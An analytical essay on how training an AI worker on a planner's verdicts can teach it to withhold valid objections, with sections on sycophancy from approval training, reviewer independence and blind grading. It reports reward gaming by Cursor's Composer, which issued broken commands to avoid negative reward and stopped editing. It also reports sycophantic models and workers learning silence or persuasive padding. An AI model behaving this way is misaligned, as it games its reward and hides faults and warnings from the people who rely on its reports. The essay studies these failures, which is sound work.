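A worker rewarded by the author's verdicts learns to raise the objections the author is likely to accept. If the author accepts most valid objections and few invalid ones, the worker learns to object when it is probably right. If the author rejects half of the valid ones, the same training can teach the worker to stay silent even when it is certain it is right. The evidence that models learn this way comes from chatbots trained on users' approval and coding tools tuned on programmers' responses, and none of it involves workers objecting to a planner's steps.

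### When an objection is worth raising

Suppose the worker believes that its objection is valid with probability $p$. The author accepts a valid objection with probability $a$ and an invalid one with probability $b$, so the false rejection rate is $1-a$ and the false acceptance rate is $b$. An accepted objection earns 1, a rejected one costs $c$, and silence earns 0. The worker gains by objecting when

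$$pa+(1-p)b>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

The left side is the chance that the author accepts. As long as $a$ is larger than $b$, the worker should object only when its confidence exceeds the threshold

$$p^{*}=\frac{\frac{c}{1+c}-b}{a-b}$$

If $b$ is 0.1 and $c$ is 1, an objection needs a better than even chance of acceptance to be worth making. In the database example, suppose the worker is 70% sure that the restore test should come before the deletion. If the author accepts 90% of valid objections, the chance of acceptance is 66% and the expected reward is 0.32. If the author accepts only 60% of them, the chance falls to 45% and the expected reward to −0.10, so the worker does better by saying nothing. The confidence threshold for objecting is 0.5 with the first author and 0.8 with the second. With an author who accepts half of all valid objections, the threshold is 1, so the worker never has a reason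 to object, since it would only break even if it were certain.

Some valid objections therefore fail to change the plan because the author rejects them, and others because the worker withholds them. To estimate the combined loss, assume that the worker's confidence is accurate and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The worker then raises a share $1-(p^{*})^2$ of the valid objections it could have raised.

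| Valid objections the author accepts ($a$) | Penalty ($c$) | Threshold ($p^{*}$) | Valid objections raised | Valid objections raised and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 68% |
| 60% | 1 | 0.8 | 36% | 22% |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 3/7 | 0.5 | 75% | 38% |

If the author accepts 60% of valid objections instead of 90%, each one is a third less likely to be accepted. But after the worker is trained on the author's verdicts, the plan benefits from less than a third as many valid objections as it would at 90%.

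This loss might not show in the author's records. If, before training, the worker raised every objection it thought of, the author who accepts 60% of valid objections would accept 35% of all the objections raised. After training, the worker raises only a fifth as many, and the author accepts 55% of them. The higher acceptance rate makes the worker look better, although the share of valid objections that change the plan has fallen from 60% to 22%.

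A developer who knows that the author is harsh can lower the penalty. If $c$ is 3/7, an objection needs only a 30% chance of acceptance to be worth raising. For the author who accepts half of valid objections, this brings the threshold back to 0.5, so the worker raises the same objections as it would for the fairest author in the table. The author still rejects half of the valid objections, but the worker no longer learns to withhold them.

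### Why one penalty can't correct a selective bias

Lowering the penalty works only if the author is equally harsh on every kind of objection. Baer and Brown's experiments suggest that people who feel ownership of an idea resist cuts more than additions. Suppose an author accepts 90% of valid objections that call for additions, 50% of valid ones that call for cuts, and 10% of invalid objections of either kind.

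| Penalty ($c$) | Threshold for additions | Threshold for removals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3/7 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1/9 | 0 | 0 |

With these numbers, the threshold for removals is always twice the threshold for additions. They are equal only at zero, where the worker gains by raising every objection it can think of. Setting $c$ to 3/7 corrects the threshold for removals, but the worker then proposes additions it thinks are as little as 25% likely to be valid. If its confidence is spread evenly as before, it raises 56% of possible invalid additions, up from 25%.

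The original penalty of 1 leaves a different problem. A worker that is 90% sure a step should be removed expects to lose 0.08 by saying so, while one that is 60% sure an extra check would help expects to gain 0.16 by proposing it. Workers would learn to propose extra checks, and plans would tend to grow. Sometimes this does no harm, because a worker that wants step 5 removed until a test succeeds can instead ask for a test before it. But if the company has a legal duty to keep the old tables, the step that deletes them has to be removed, whatever other steps are added.

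Until someone adjusts the penalty, a uniformly harsh author does more damage than a selective one, because the worker stops objecting. Once the developer can adjust it, selective bias does more lasting harm to what the worker learns, because no single penalty corrects it. Selective bias is also harder to notice. If half of the valid objections are removals, the selective author accepts 70% of valid objections overall. A developer who set $c$ to suit that average would choose 2/3, which gives thresholds of 0.375 for additions and 0.75 for removals.

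Separate penalties for additions and removals would solve the problem in principle, but they would require reliable estimates of $a$ and $b$ for each kind of objection, and someone to sort the objections. The worker's request to run step 6 before step 5 would be hard to sort, because it neither adds nor removes a step.

### What the model leaves out

The calculation assumes that the worker judges its own chances accurately, has learned how the author responds, and always chooses the option with the higher expected reward. It also assumes that the verdict depends only on whether the objection is valid. In practice, a worker can make the author more likely to accept an objection, even an invalid one, by wording it more persuasively.

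The model treats every fault as equally serious, but a threshold of 0.5 that is reasonable for a typo in a log message is much too high for an irreversible deletion. A worker that thinks there is a 10% chance of losing the customer records should say so. Even the author who accepts 90% of valid objections would accept this one only 18% of the time, so raising it is worthwhile for the worker only if the penalty is below about 0.22. This problem exists even with a fair author, and bias makes it worse.

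A worker that has stopped proposing removals also gets no more verdicts on them. If a fairer planner takes over, the worker may never find out unless the developer makes it raise some objections it would normally withhold.

### Coding tools that learned to avoid bad grades

The simplified reward that Jain and colleagues describe for Cursor's Tab fits the same model, with the penalty for a rejected suggestion set at a third of the reward for an accepted one. A programmer loses little when Tab suggests nothing, but the company could lose its records if the worker doesn't object to step 5.

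Jackson and colleagues describe two unintended ways that Cursor's coding agent, Composer, found to avoid penalties. In one, it exploited how the team handled invalid commands. Composer sometimes has to issue a command, for example to read a file, and at first the team discarded every training example in which the command was invalid. Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the negative reward. The team fixed this by counting the broken commands as failures.

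Later, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Asking is often right, but the reward never began to favour editing again, and the rate of edits would have kept falling steeply. The team noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. This is the company's own account and it gives no figures for the decline, but it shows a deployed system learning to avoid a penalty by doing less. Cursor could see the problem because users ask for edits and notice when none arrive. Nobody asks for an objection, so a worker that withholds one looks the same as a worker that found nothing wrong.

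### Sycophancy from approval training

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Sharma and colleagues argued in an influential 2023 study that human approval contributes to it. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) summarises the study as finding that five leading AI assistants all behaved sycophantically, and that the human ratings used in training tended to favour answers that matched the user's views over accurate ones.

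Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a slight preference among raters can become a strong habit in a model. They study training that maximises a reward while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point. If $\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)$ is the chance that the original model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $r$ is the reward, then the ideal result of training is

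$$\pi_{\beta}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where a larger $\beta$ means stronger training. Each response becomes more or less common according to its reward, and stronger training exaggerates the differences.

For the worker that expects to lose 0.10 by objecting, the formula multiplies the odds of an objection by $e^{-0.1\beta}$. If the worker originally objected half the time in such cases, it would object 27% of the time with $\beta$ at 10 and less than 1% of the time with $\beta$ at 50. This difference comes only from the strength of training, since the author's verdicts are the same at both values of $\beta$.

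Shapira and colleagues emphasise that training amplifies a bias in the reward but doesn't create one. They also show that a model changes little if it almost always gave the same kind of answer before training. In their computational experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common, and training shifted the models' behaviour in every configuration they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy. A smaller penalty for rejected objections would serve a similar purpose, and its size would be just as hard to choose.

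The best-known failure in a deployed product came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT and withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The other changes included how the model used its memory of past conversations, so the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

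Before the launch, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because its standard evaluations looked good and the users who tried the model liked it. Users' approval was part of both the training and the test. A developer who trained workers on a planner's verdicts and then evaluated them by how often the planner accepted their objections would repeat the mistake.

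Training on approval may not be the only cause of sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models from five families, taken from different stages of training. They asked multiple-choice questions and measured how the answers changed when someone suggested a wrong option. Models that had only learned to predict text already leaned towards the suggested answer, and did so more when it came from a professor than when it came from an unreliable source. A worker could defer to its manager's plan for the same reason, whoever grades its objections.

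The results were different when a user pushed back in conversation. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the text-prediction models mostly kept their answers, but every version with further training gave up its answer more often than the model it came from. If the user named another answer, most of the further-trained models abandoned firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones. A worker like this might drop a sound objection as soon as the planner mentioned a second copy.

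Some of the model versions that backed down had been trained only to imitate example answers, not on preferences, so approval rewards can't be the only cause. Yao and colleagues also cite recent studies that disagree about which stage of training matters most. Their own models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a multiple-choice answer is much simpler than an objection to a plan.

### Review tools tuned on authors' responses

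Some developers already tune automated critics on the responses of the people whose work the critics review. Cursor's Bugbot looks for bugs in proposed code changes, and its main measure of success is the *resolution rate*, the share of reported bugs that the author fixes before the change goes into the project. Cursor uses a language model to decide which bugs the author fixed, and staff checked its decisions with the authors. Those checks support the count of fixes but don't show that the unfixed reports were wrong.

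Zhao, in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, nevertheless treats them as wrong. He writes that authors resolved 52% of the bugs Bugbot reported in July 2025, "indicating the rest were false positives". For much of its history, the company tested changes to Bugbot and released those that raised the resolution rate, which later reached 78%. Bugbot now also writes its own rules for each project, based partly on authors' downvotes and replies to its comments. The rules are extra instructions and don't retrain the underlying model. But if a project's authors keep dismissing valid warnings about missing tests, a rule could stop Bugbot from giving them.

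Zhao reports that Bugbot finds more bugs than before, so the results so far don't suggest that it is falling silent. One reason may be that it also learns from human reviewers' comments about problems it missed. This penalises silence, which the simple model does not do. A developer could discourage silence among a planner's workers in the same way, by having someone else also look for faults in the plan and penalising workers for missing them.

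Some teams make similar adjustments by hand. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 25% of respondents reported putting feedback from human review into the AI reviewer's instructions, and 11% reported scaling back AI review after negative feedback from developers. Scaling back makes sense if the comments were poor, but it also leads to fewer valid comments that authors didn't want to hear.

Whether this tuning does harm depends on how well authors' responses track the quality of the comments. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer et al., 2026) ranks review tools on GitHub by these responses, counting a suggestion as useful if the author acted on it. Experts who had not seen the responses assessed 150 comments and judged that 60.7% identified real problems. Across 11 tools, those whose comments the experts found more accurate also tended to have more of their suggestions adopted (rank correlation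 0.69). Authors' responses therefore contain information about quality, at least when averaged over many authors, but a worker that answers to a single planner doesn't get that averaging.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a small language model on these responses. They gave it pairs of suggestions on the same code change, one the author had acted on and one the author had ignored, and trained it to prefer the first. They trained another copy on the same pairs with the labels swapped. They compared each model's comments with the problems that authors fixed in 60 other code changes, using a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a model finds more of those problems and raises fewer others. The correctly trained model scored 0.56, the untrained one 0.53 and the one with swapped labels 0.50.

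The experiment suggests that a model can learn authors' preferences from their responses, though the evidence is weak because the margins of error overlap widely. The experiment can't show whether the model became a better critic, because the test also used authors' actions as the standard. The team acknowledges that its benchmark scores a suggestion that someone valued but left for later the same as one that was wrong. Most of the team work for Martian, which runs the benchmark, and two work for companies whose tools it ranks.

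Larger datasets don't remove this ambiguity. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) classifies 56.3% of the reviews it collected from the tool CodeRabbit as rejected, a category that includes both incorrect reviews and those that conflicted with the developer's preferences. A model trained on that label would learn to avoid both. For accepted reviews, *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) argues that even an applied edit doesn't establish that the problem was fixed.

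### Why myopic training leaves the incentive in place

Myopic training removes the incentive for multi-step manipulation. Without it, a worker might raise easy objections to win the planner's trust, so that the planner would later accept a bad one. Under myopic training, the early objections earn no credit when the planner accepts a later one, so the worker isn't taught this strategy.

But an objection and its verdict belong to the same step, so the incentive to influence the verdict remains. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of convincing a human rater that an action will turn out well. A worker can still learn to withhold an unwelcome objection or to present a weak one persuasively, because the reward for either comes as soon as the planner responds.

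Myopic training also removes a reason to object. A worker with an outcome reward loses reward if the company deletes the old tables and then finds that the backup is faulty, so it may gain by objecting to step 5 even if this is likely to annoy the planner. A myopic worker has already received its reward for that step, so it loses nothing when the data disappears. Adding an outcome reward would restore the incentive for multi-step manipulation, so the verdict itself has to reward the worker for raising valid objections.

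Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, and combining their method with others that improve the overseer's judgement. Smaller steps would help a planner who rejects a valid objection because it is hard to understand, but would do less for one who understands it and is reluctant to change the plan.

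## What do independent reviewers add, and what do they cost?

Independent reviewers have no stake in the plan, so they have less reason to protect it by rejecting valid objections. The best evidence that independence matters comes from factory inspections in India, where false reports fell by 80% after researchers changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors. But outsiders usually know less about the plan, and they make their own mistakes, such as preferring longer criticism. None of this evidence comes from people grading an AI worker's objections, so it shows which risks to expect but not how large they would be.

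### Who chooses, pays and dismisses the reviewer

Someone who didn't write the plan can still depend on the person who did. If the planner picks the reviewer, pays them from the project's budget or can ask for someone else next time, the reviewer has a reason to side with the planner. A company could use any of these reviewers:

| Reviewer | Who selects them | Who pays them | Who can dismiss them |
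|---|---|---|---|
| Another planner | The planner or their shared manager | The company, as part of a normal salary | The shared manager |
| A central pool | A coordinator, preferably at random | A budget separate from the project | The coordinator |
| An outside panel | Whoever commissions the panel | The same body, for a fixed fee | The same body, by not hiring them again |
| A second AI system | Whoever chooses the model and writes its instructions | The company or the developer | Anyone who can replace the model or change its instructions |

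Another planner understands the work and is easy to find, but may be a rival or a friend. Huang, Shum and colleagues (2017) found in *Discovery of Bias and Strategic Behavior in Crowdsourced Performance Assessment* that staff at a professional services firm in China marked down colleagues who had met the objective requirements for promotion. A rival planner might accept a weak objection because it makes the plan's author look careless, and a friend might reject a valid one. Goldberg and colleagues describe rings of researchers who arrange to review one another's papers favorably. Two planners who regularly grade objections to each other's plans could start favoring each other without discussing it.

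Random assignment from a central pool makes such bargains harder, because a planner doesn't know who will grade the next objection. But the pool is only as independent as its coordinator, and a coordinator who reports to the head of planning may prefer reviewers who cause little trouble. Members of an outside panel, like the physicians who judged the alerts at Penda Health, don't have careers inside the company, but they also know the least about the project.

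An AI reviewer has no career to protect. But a planner who can choose the model or edit its instructions can effectively pick the reviewer by trying different versions until one rejects the objection.

### Auditors of Indian factories

In the Indian state of Gujarat, the most polluting factories have to submit an environmental audit every year. Under the normal system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Regulators, auditors and factories all told researchers that the reports were unreliable, even though auditors needed scientific qualifications, had to be recertified every two years and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, less than the cost of taking the measurements properly, so some auditors presumably didn't take them.

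Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system. They took all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions and randomly chose about half of them for four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
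- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported that a factory met the pollution standard 29% of the time, and many of these false readings fell just below the legal limit. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the factories in the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from honest firms replacing dishonest ones.

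Because the team introduced the changes as a package, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Repeated readings would do little if auditors still benefited from a reputation for leniency, and higher pay would do little if nobody checked the work. Random assignment wouldn't be enough if the fee didn't cover the cost of an audit. A company that paid reviewers from a central budget but let planners choose them would be copying only part of the system and might get little benefit.

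Factories in the new system also reduced their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The regulator gave them good reason to by reserving its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit. An independent grade on an objection would put similar pressure on a planner only if someone acted on grades that contradicted the planner's decisions.

Falsely reporting compliance and rejecting a valid objection both leave a real problem in place. But the auditors had a financial motive to mislead, and many must have known their readings were wrong, whereas a planner who rejects the request for a restore test may sincerely believe it is unnecessary. The 80% is therefore not an estimate of how much fairer verdicts would become, though it is stronger evidence against letting planners hire their own reviewers, as the factories hired their auditors. Pollution readings are also easier to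 check than objections, because an engineer can measure the same chimney again, while two careful people can disagree about whether a plan needs another step.

### Knowledge and bias in the same person

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) faces a similar choice when it awards research grants. Scientists who work on the same subject as an applicant can judge the proposal best, but may want their own subject to get the money. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that reviewers were better informed about projects in their own area but also more biased.

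Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased* (2013) gives estimates from an earlier version of the research, based on more than 100,000 applications. Each additional permanent committee member who did related work raised an application's chance of funding by 3%. One such member also made the committee over 50% more sensitive to the application's quality. Li measured quality by counting publications and citations that came from the preliminary work described in the application, which scientists often publish even if they don't get the grant. She couldn't use what applicants achieved after the decision, because only the winners had grant money to spend on research.

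According to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li estimated that excluding closely linked reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by about 3%, because the benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias. Li also warns that scientists who expect a biased committee may put less effort into their research and applications, a longer-term harm that the estimate leaves out. A similar loss occurs when a worker stops raising objections because the planner rejects them.

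None of the NIH reviewers was judging their own application, so they most closely resemble a colleague who has planned other database migrations. The planner of this migration knows even more than that colleague but also has a larger stake, and we can't tell from Li's results which matters more. The results are evidence against choosing a reviewer who knows nothing about databases merely because that person is certain to be neutral.

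### The case for the author

In the database example, one argument for letting the planner grade the objection is that the planner may know more than an outsider. Suppose the second copy of the records exists, and the planner knows where it is and when somebody last loaded it. An outsider who sees only the eight steps and the worker's objection would probably accept the objection, because testing a backup before deleting the original is usually good advice. The worker would then be rewarded for an invalid objection and learn to ask for the same test on every migration.

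Much of a planner's knowledge is harder to pass on than the location of a file. The planner may have scheduled the deletion early to prevent a problem they saw in an earlier migration, which went wrong because two teams kept writing to different sets of tables. Code authors who defended their designs against AI comments often gave reasons of this kind. If the records disappear, the planner also has to explain why and help rebuild them. Nobody is likely to blame an outsider for approving an unnecessary test that delays the project by a day, so an outsider may be too willing to approve precautions.

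The grader needs the planner's knowledge, but someone else can sometimes do the grading. An outsider can ask whether a second copy of the data exists, and the planner can reply with its location and a record of the last successful restore. Requiring that evidence is useful in itself because it can expose untested backups like the ones GitLab's staff relied on.

It is hard for an outside reviewer to share the planner's sense that two teams writing to different tables is a bigger danger than a faulty backup. The reviewer then has to trust the planner's judgement or overrule someone who knows more. The case for having planners grade objections to their own plans is strongest in such situations, but a planner's one-sided search for reasons can also do the most harm there. Li told the American Economic Association that separating reviewers' information from their conflicts of interest is "a much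 harder problem" than wanting one without the other.

### How outsiders misjudge criticism

Outsiders can be wrong even when they have all the relevant facts. In a randomised trial at the NeurIPS conference, Goldberg and colleagues lengthened ten reviews without adding anything useful. They repeated the summary in other sections, copied in the paper's abstract and wrote out the answers to multiple-choice questions, which raised the average length from 268 words to 755. They then showed either the original or the padded version to 458 people who had reviewed other papers at the conference.

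The padded reviews scored 4.29 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.73 for the originals. The largest effect was on coverage, where padding added 0.83 points on a five-point scale even though the longer reviews covered nothing new. A worker rewarded by graders like these could learn to pad a weak objection with restatements of the plan. A planner might plausibly be harder to impress, because they would notice an objection that mostly repeats their plan, but the trial left out authors and so didn't test this.

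Outsiders also disagree with one another. Goldberg and colleagues checked how often two people who had graded the same two reviews preferred different ones. Excluding ties, the graders disagreed in 28% to 32% of cases, depending on whether the score was for overall quality or a particular criterion, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen at random.

A simple model gives a sense of how unreliable a single grader might be. Assume that one review in each pair really is better, and that every grader has the same independent chance $e$ of choosing the wrong one. Two graders disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so a disagreement rate of 30% implies

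$$2e(1-e)=0.30\quad\Rightarrow\quad e\approx 0.18$$

A majority of three graders would be wrong with probability $3e^2(1-e)+e^3$, or about 9%. Using three graders would halve the error rate but triple the grading work. Padding would still work, because all three would tend to prefer the longer objection. Some of the disagreement may also come from graders valuing different things, in which case it makes little sense to call one of them wrong.

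Doing research can make an outsider more confident without making them more accurate. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), non-experts judged an AI system's answers to difficult questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. The researchers told participants that the AI was right most of the time but not always. Its actual accuracy was 75%.

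In one of the two experiments, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions each. They read the AI's answer and reasoning, then researched each question online for about 20 minutes. By the end, they were more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. This happened even in a later group that earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people took any fact that supported part of the AI's argument as support for its conclusion. An outsider checking the worker's objection could make the same mistake. They might confirm that backups often fail, that deleting tables is irreversible and that experts recommend restore tests, but never find out that this company has a second copy.

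The freelancers were right about 74% of the time, no better than if they had accepted every answer the AI gave. Ten other people did the same research without seeing the AI's answers and were right 73% of the time. Two of the ten scored higher than all 106 freelancers, and two others scored lower than nearly all the freelancers. A group of ten is too small to show that working without the AI's answers is better.

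In the other experiment, 192 people discussed four questions with an AI system. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. Reading them made no clear difference to overall accuracy, which was 73% for this half and 69% for the rest. But when the AI was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more often right. This finding is tentative because the team hadn't planned the analysis in advance. If it holds for objections, an outsider should read both the worker's case for moving step 5 and the best case for leaving it where it is.

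The conversations in that experiment used a version of GPT-3.5, and the freelancers saw answers from a version of GPT-4, both from 2023. Some participants caught errors because GPT-3.5 contradicted itself under questioning. A newer model with more consistent arguments would give an outsider fewer such clues. A newer model would also be right more often, so deferring to it would do less harm on average.

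The results suggest that outsiders could accept too many of a worker's objections, whereas planners probably accept too few. But the outsiders' bias depends on what they expect. Recchia and colleagues' participants believed that the AI was usually right. A reviewer who has learned that four in five objections are invalid would expect the worker to be usually wrong, and the same bias could then lead them to reject valid objections.

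Which error matters more depends on the plan. Take the earlier example of 100 objections, 20 of them valid, where the planner rejected 8 valid objections and accepted 4 invalid ones. Suppose that an outsider would reject only 4 valid objections but accept 12 invalid ones. The outsider makes 16 mistakes and the planner makes 12. If leaving a fault in the plan costs $k$ times as much as making an unnecessary change, the outsider does less damage when

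$$4k+12<8k+4$$

This is true whenever $k$ is greater than 2. An undetected fault in the step that deletes customer records easily meets that condition, but an untidy log message probably doesn't.

The choice between the same two graders would also affect when workers object. If the penalty for a rejected objection equals the reward for an accepted one, then by the earlier threshold formula a worker would object only when at least 82% sure under the planner and at least 54% sure under the outsider. The outsider would therefore hear about more real faults, but also more false alarms.

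### Delay, expense and influence over time

An outside reviewer doesn't have to hold up the migration, since the grade can wait. But a reviewer who grades the objection after the migration has gone smoothly may think the worker was worrying about nothing, which would make the grade partly an outcome reward. To avoid this, the company could save the evidence that was available when the worker objected and show the reviewer only that.

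Reviewing also takes time and money. Recchia and colleagues paid the freelancers $17.50 per question for about 20 minutes of research. At that rate, 100 objections would cost $1,750 and take about 33 hours. Database specialists would charge more than non-experts. In Gujarat the new audit fee was nearly twice what factories had been paying, mostly because the old price didn't cover a proper audit. A company that chooses the cheapest reviewers may get verdicts from people who haven't checked anything. Having outsiders review only a sample of objections would cost less.

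Reviewers can also come to depend on the people they review, a problem usually called *capture*. Gujarat's rules already limited an audit firm to three years in a row at the same factory, but this didn't prevent false reports, because an auditor known to be lenient could always find another factory. Rotating reviewers among planners would fail for the same reason if planners could still choose whom to ask. Random assignment deals with that problem, but the experiment lasted only two years, so it doesn't show whether auditors and factories would eventually have found new ways to accommodate each other. In a company, planners might complain about strict reviewers until the coordinator stops using them.

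Planners may also put less effort into changes that others impose on them. Schoorman's study of real employees is only weak evidence of this. It found that supervisors who had opposed a hiring later gave that employee lower ratings, but it didn't measure effort. If a reviewer forces the planner to run the restore test first, the planner might assign it to the least experienced engineer and treat any delay as proof that the test was a mistake. This problem arises only when the reviewer can change the plan as well as grade objections to it.

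### AI systems as reviewers

A second AI system could grade objections faster and more cheaply than a human panel. If it had access to the company's systems, it could look for the second copy directly instead of relying on the planner's word. The developer would have to avoid training it on planners' reactions, which would teach it their biases.

The main worry is that the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the worker. AI systems learn from much of the same text, so they may get some of the same facts wrong. Suppose the worker objects to step 5 on the mistaken ground that the backup program skips large tables. A reviewer that makes the same mistake would accept the objection and reward it. Shared errors of this kind raise the false acceptance rate. If both systems miss a fault in the plan, the worker doesn't object and the reviewer has nothing to grade. Having the reviewer search for faults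 itself wouldn't help much in that case either.

A developer could easily underestimate the problem. Suppose that 30 of every 100 invalid objections rest on a false belief that both systems hold, and that the reviewer accepts 80% of those and 5% of the others. Its false acceptance rate is then 27.5%. But a test on invalid objections written by people, who don't share those beliefs, would have given a rate of about 5%.

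The evidence on AI reviewers bears on this only indirectly. Recchia and colleagues tried to automate the checking that their participants had done. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to break answers into separate facts, checked each fact with web searches and had the model combine the results into a verdict. This was no more accurate than asking a model the original question directly. They also cite a 2025 study by Sinha and others, which found that language models often couldn't show what was wrong with a subtly incorrect program, even when they could write a correct one. A system that plans migrations well may still fail to find the flaw in a convincing objection.

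More capable reviewers may do better, but this is hard to establish. Recchia and colleagues describe research by Engels and others in which stronger AI judges were better at deciding debates between AI systems. They point out that the stronger judges may have already known the answers. Knowledge like that wouldn't help with the database plan, because an AI system can't tell from general knowledge whether this company has a second copy.

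AI reviewers also have some of the weaknesses of human ones. Goldberg and colleagues cite several studies in which language models strongly preferred longer answers, so padding an objection could work on them too. In a 2024 experiment by Kenton and others, which Recchia and colleagues discuss, weak language models acted as judges. Seeing arguments for both sides didn't consistently help them overall. It helped when the AI they were judging was wrong, much as it did for people, but made them less accurate when that AI was right. Recchia and colleagues didn't find that drop in accuracy among their human participants.

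An AI reviewer may also be too quick to agree with the planner. The models that Yao and colleagues tested often gave up correct answers when a user expressed doubt. If the planner can reply to the reviewer, a confident statement that the second copy exists might change its verdict. The verdict would then reflect the planner's bias, and it would come from a reviewer that knows less than the planner. Requiring the reviewer to find the copy, or to see a record of a successful restore, would make the verdict depend less on how confidently the planner writes.

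## What can blind grading hide, and what does hiding it cost?

Blind grading can stop an outside reviewer from deferring to a senior planner or copying someone else's verdict. It can't stop planners from recognising their own plans, so the practical solution is for them to exchange plans with the names removed. Studies of peer review suggest that names can change reviewers' judgements a great deal. Hiding them takes time, often fails among close colleagues, and can remove facts needed to judge whether an objection is valid. The evidence comes from scientific papers, grant applications, computer code and forensic work, and none of it involves objections to a plan.

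### Four facts a company could hide

| Hidden fact | Bias this could remove | Can the company hide it from the plan's author? |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the plan | Loyalty to one's own work, deference to a senior planner, friendship or rivalry | No, because authors recognise their plans |
| Who or what objected | Distrust of AI, or resentment of a particular colleague | Partly |
| What other graders decided | Copying their verdicts | Yes, until the author has entered a verdict |
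| Whether the plan has already changed | Treating the planner's decision as the right answer | No, because the author makes the decision |

If only AI workers raise objections, the planner knows without a label that an AI wrote each one, and the company can hide only which AI it was. Mixing in objections from human colleagues would make the source uncertain, but the wording might still reveal it. In code review, for example, people ask far more questions than AI tools do.

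Other graders' verdicts are the easiest to hide, because software can withhold them until the grader has finished. These verdicts can sway even experts. According to *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, fingerprint examiners who heard that an earlier evaluation had wrongly declared a match were likely to reverse their own previous decision that the prints matched.

A change to the plan could bias a reviewer for or against the objection. If the planner has already moved the restore test ahead of step 5, the reviewer may take this as admitting the worker was right. If the old tables are already gone, the reviewer may see little point in accepting the objection. Neither fact affects whether the objection was valid. The peer review and forensic studies don't test this kind of hiding, so the case for it rests on reasoning alone.

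### Ways round an author's recognition

A coordinator could reword the plan so that its author doesn't recognise it. In the experiments that presented people's own arguments as a stranger's, about half the participants noticed, although the arguments were only short answers to logic problems. A planner who has spent weeks on eight steps would be harder to fool. Rewording also can't remove the facts needed to judge an objection. The database objection, for example, depends on whether a second copy of the records exists and whether anyone has tested it, and the planner will recognise the plan from those details.

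The coordinator could instead mix the objection with nine others about other people's plans. Forensic laboratories can use a similar method, the evidence line-up, in which an examiner picks the right reference sample from a set that includes decoys. The line-up works because the examiner doesn't know which sample came from the suspect, whereas planners know which plan is theirs.

Delaying the grading isn't much better. After six months a planner may have forgotten some details, but they will still remember moving the company's customer records. They will also know how the migration turned out, and the worker will have waited six months for its grade.

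The remaining option is exchange, in which each planner grades objections to somebody else's plan. Applicants for telescope time at the ALMA observatory already review each other's proposals in this way. Each team names a reviewer, who ranks ten other proposals without seeing who wrote them. If the reviewer doesn't finish, the observatory rejects the team's own proposal. *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* (2022) reports that about 90% of assignments in the first year matched the reviewer's expertise, and that applicants found 73% of the comments helpful.

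*Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* compares five years of this scheme with eight years of expert panels and finds broadly similar patterns in the rankings. In 2025, however, reviewers rated 10% of the written reviews as low quality. ALMA introduced exchange and full anonymity at the same time, so the results can't show how much hiding the names contributed.

### Whether names change an outsider's judgement

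Once someone else grades the objection, hiding the planner's name is worthwhile only if the name would have affected the verdict. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) tested whether authors' names and affiliations affect reviewers' verdicts, using 500 papers submitted to a computer science conference. Each paper had four reviewers, two who could see the authors' names and affiliations (*single-blind* review) and two who couldn't (*double-blind* review). The researchers used the double-blind scores to estimate each paper's quality, then checked whether fame or affiliation helped predict the single-blind reviewers' recommendations.

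The odds of a favourable recommendation were 1.63 times as high for papers with a famous author, 1.58 times as high for papers from a top university and 2.10 times as high for papers from a top company. A famous author would raise a 30% chance of a favourable recommendation to 41%, and a top company would raise it to 47%.

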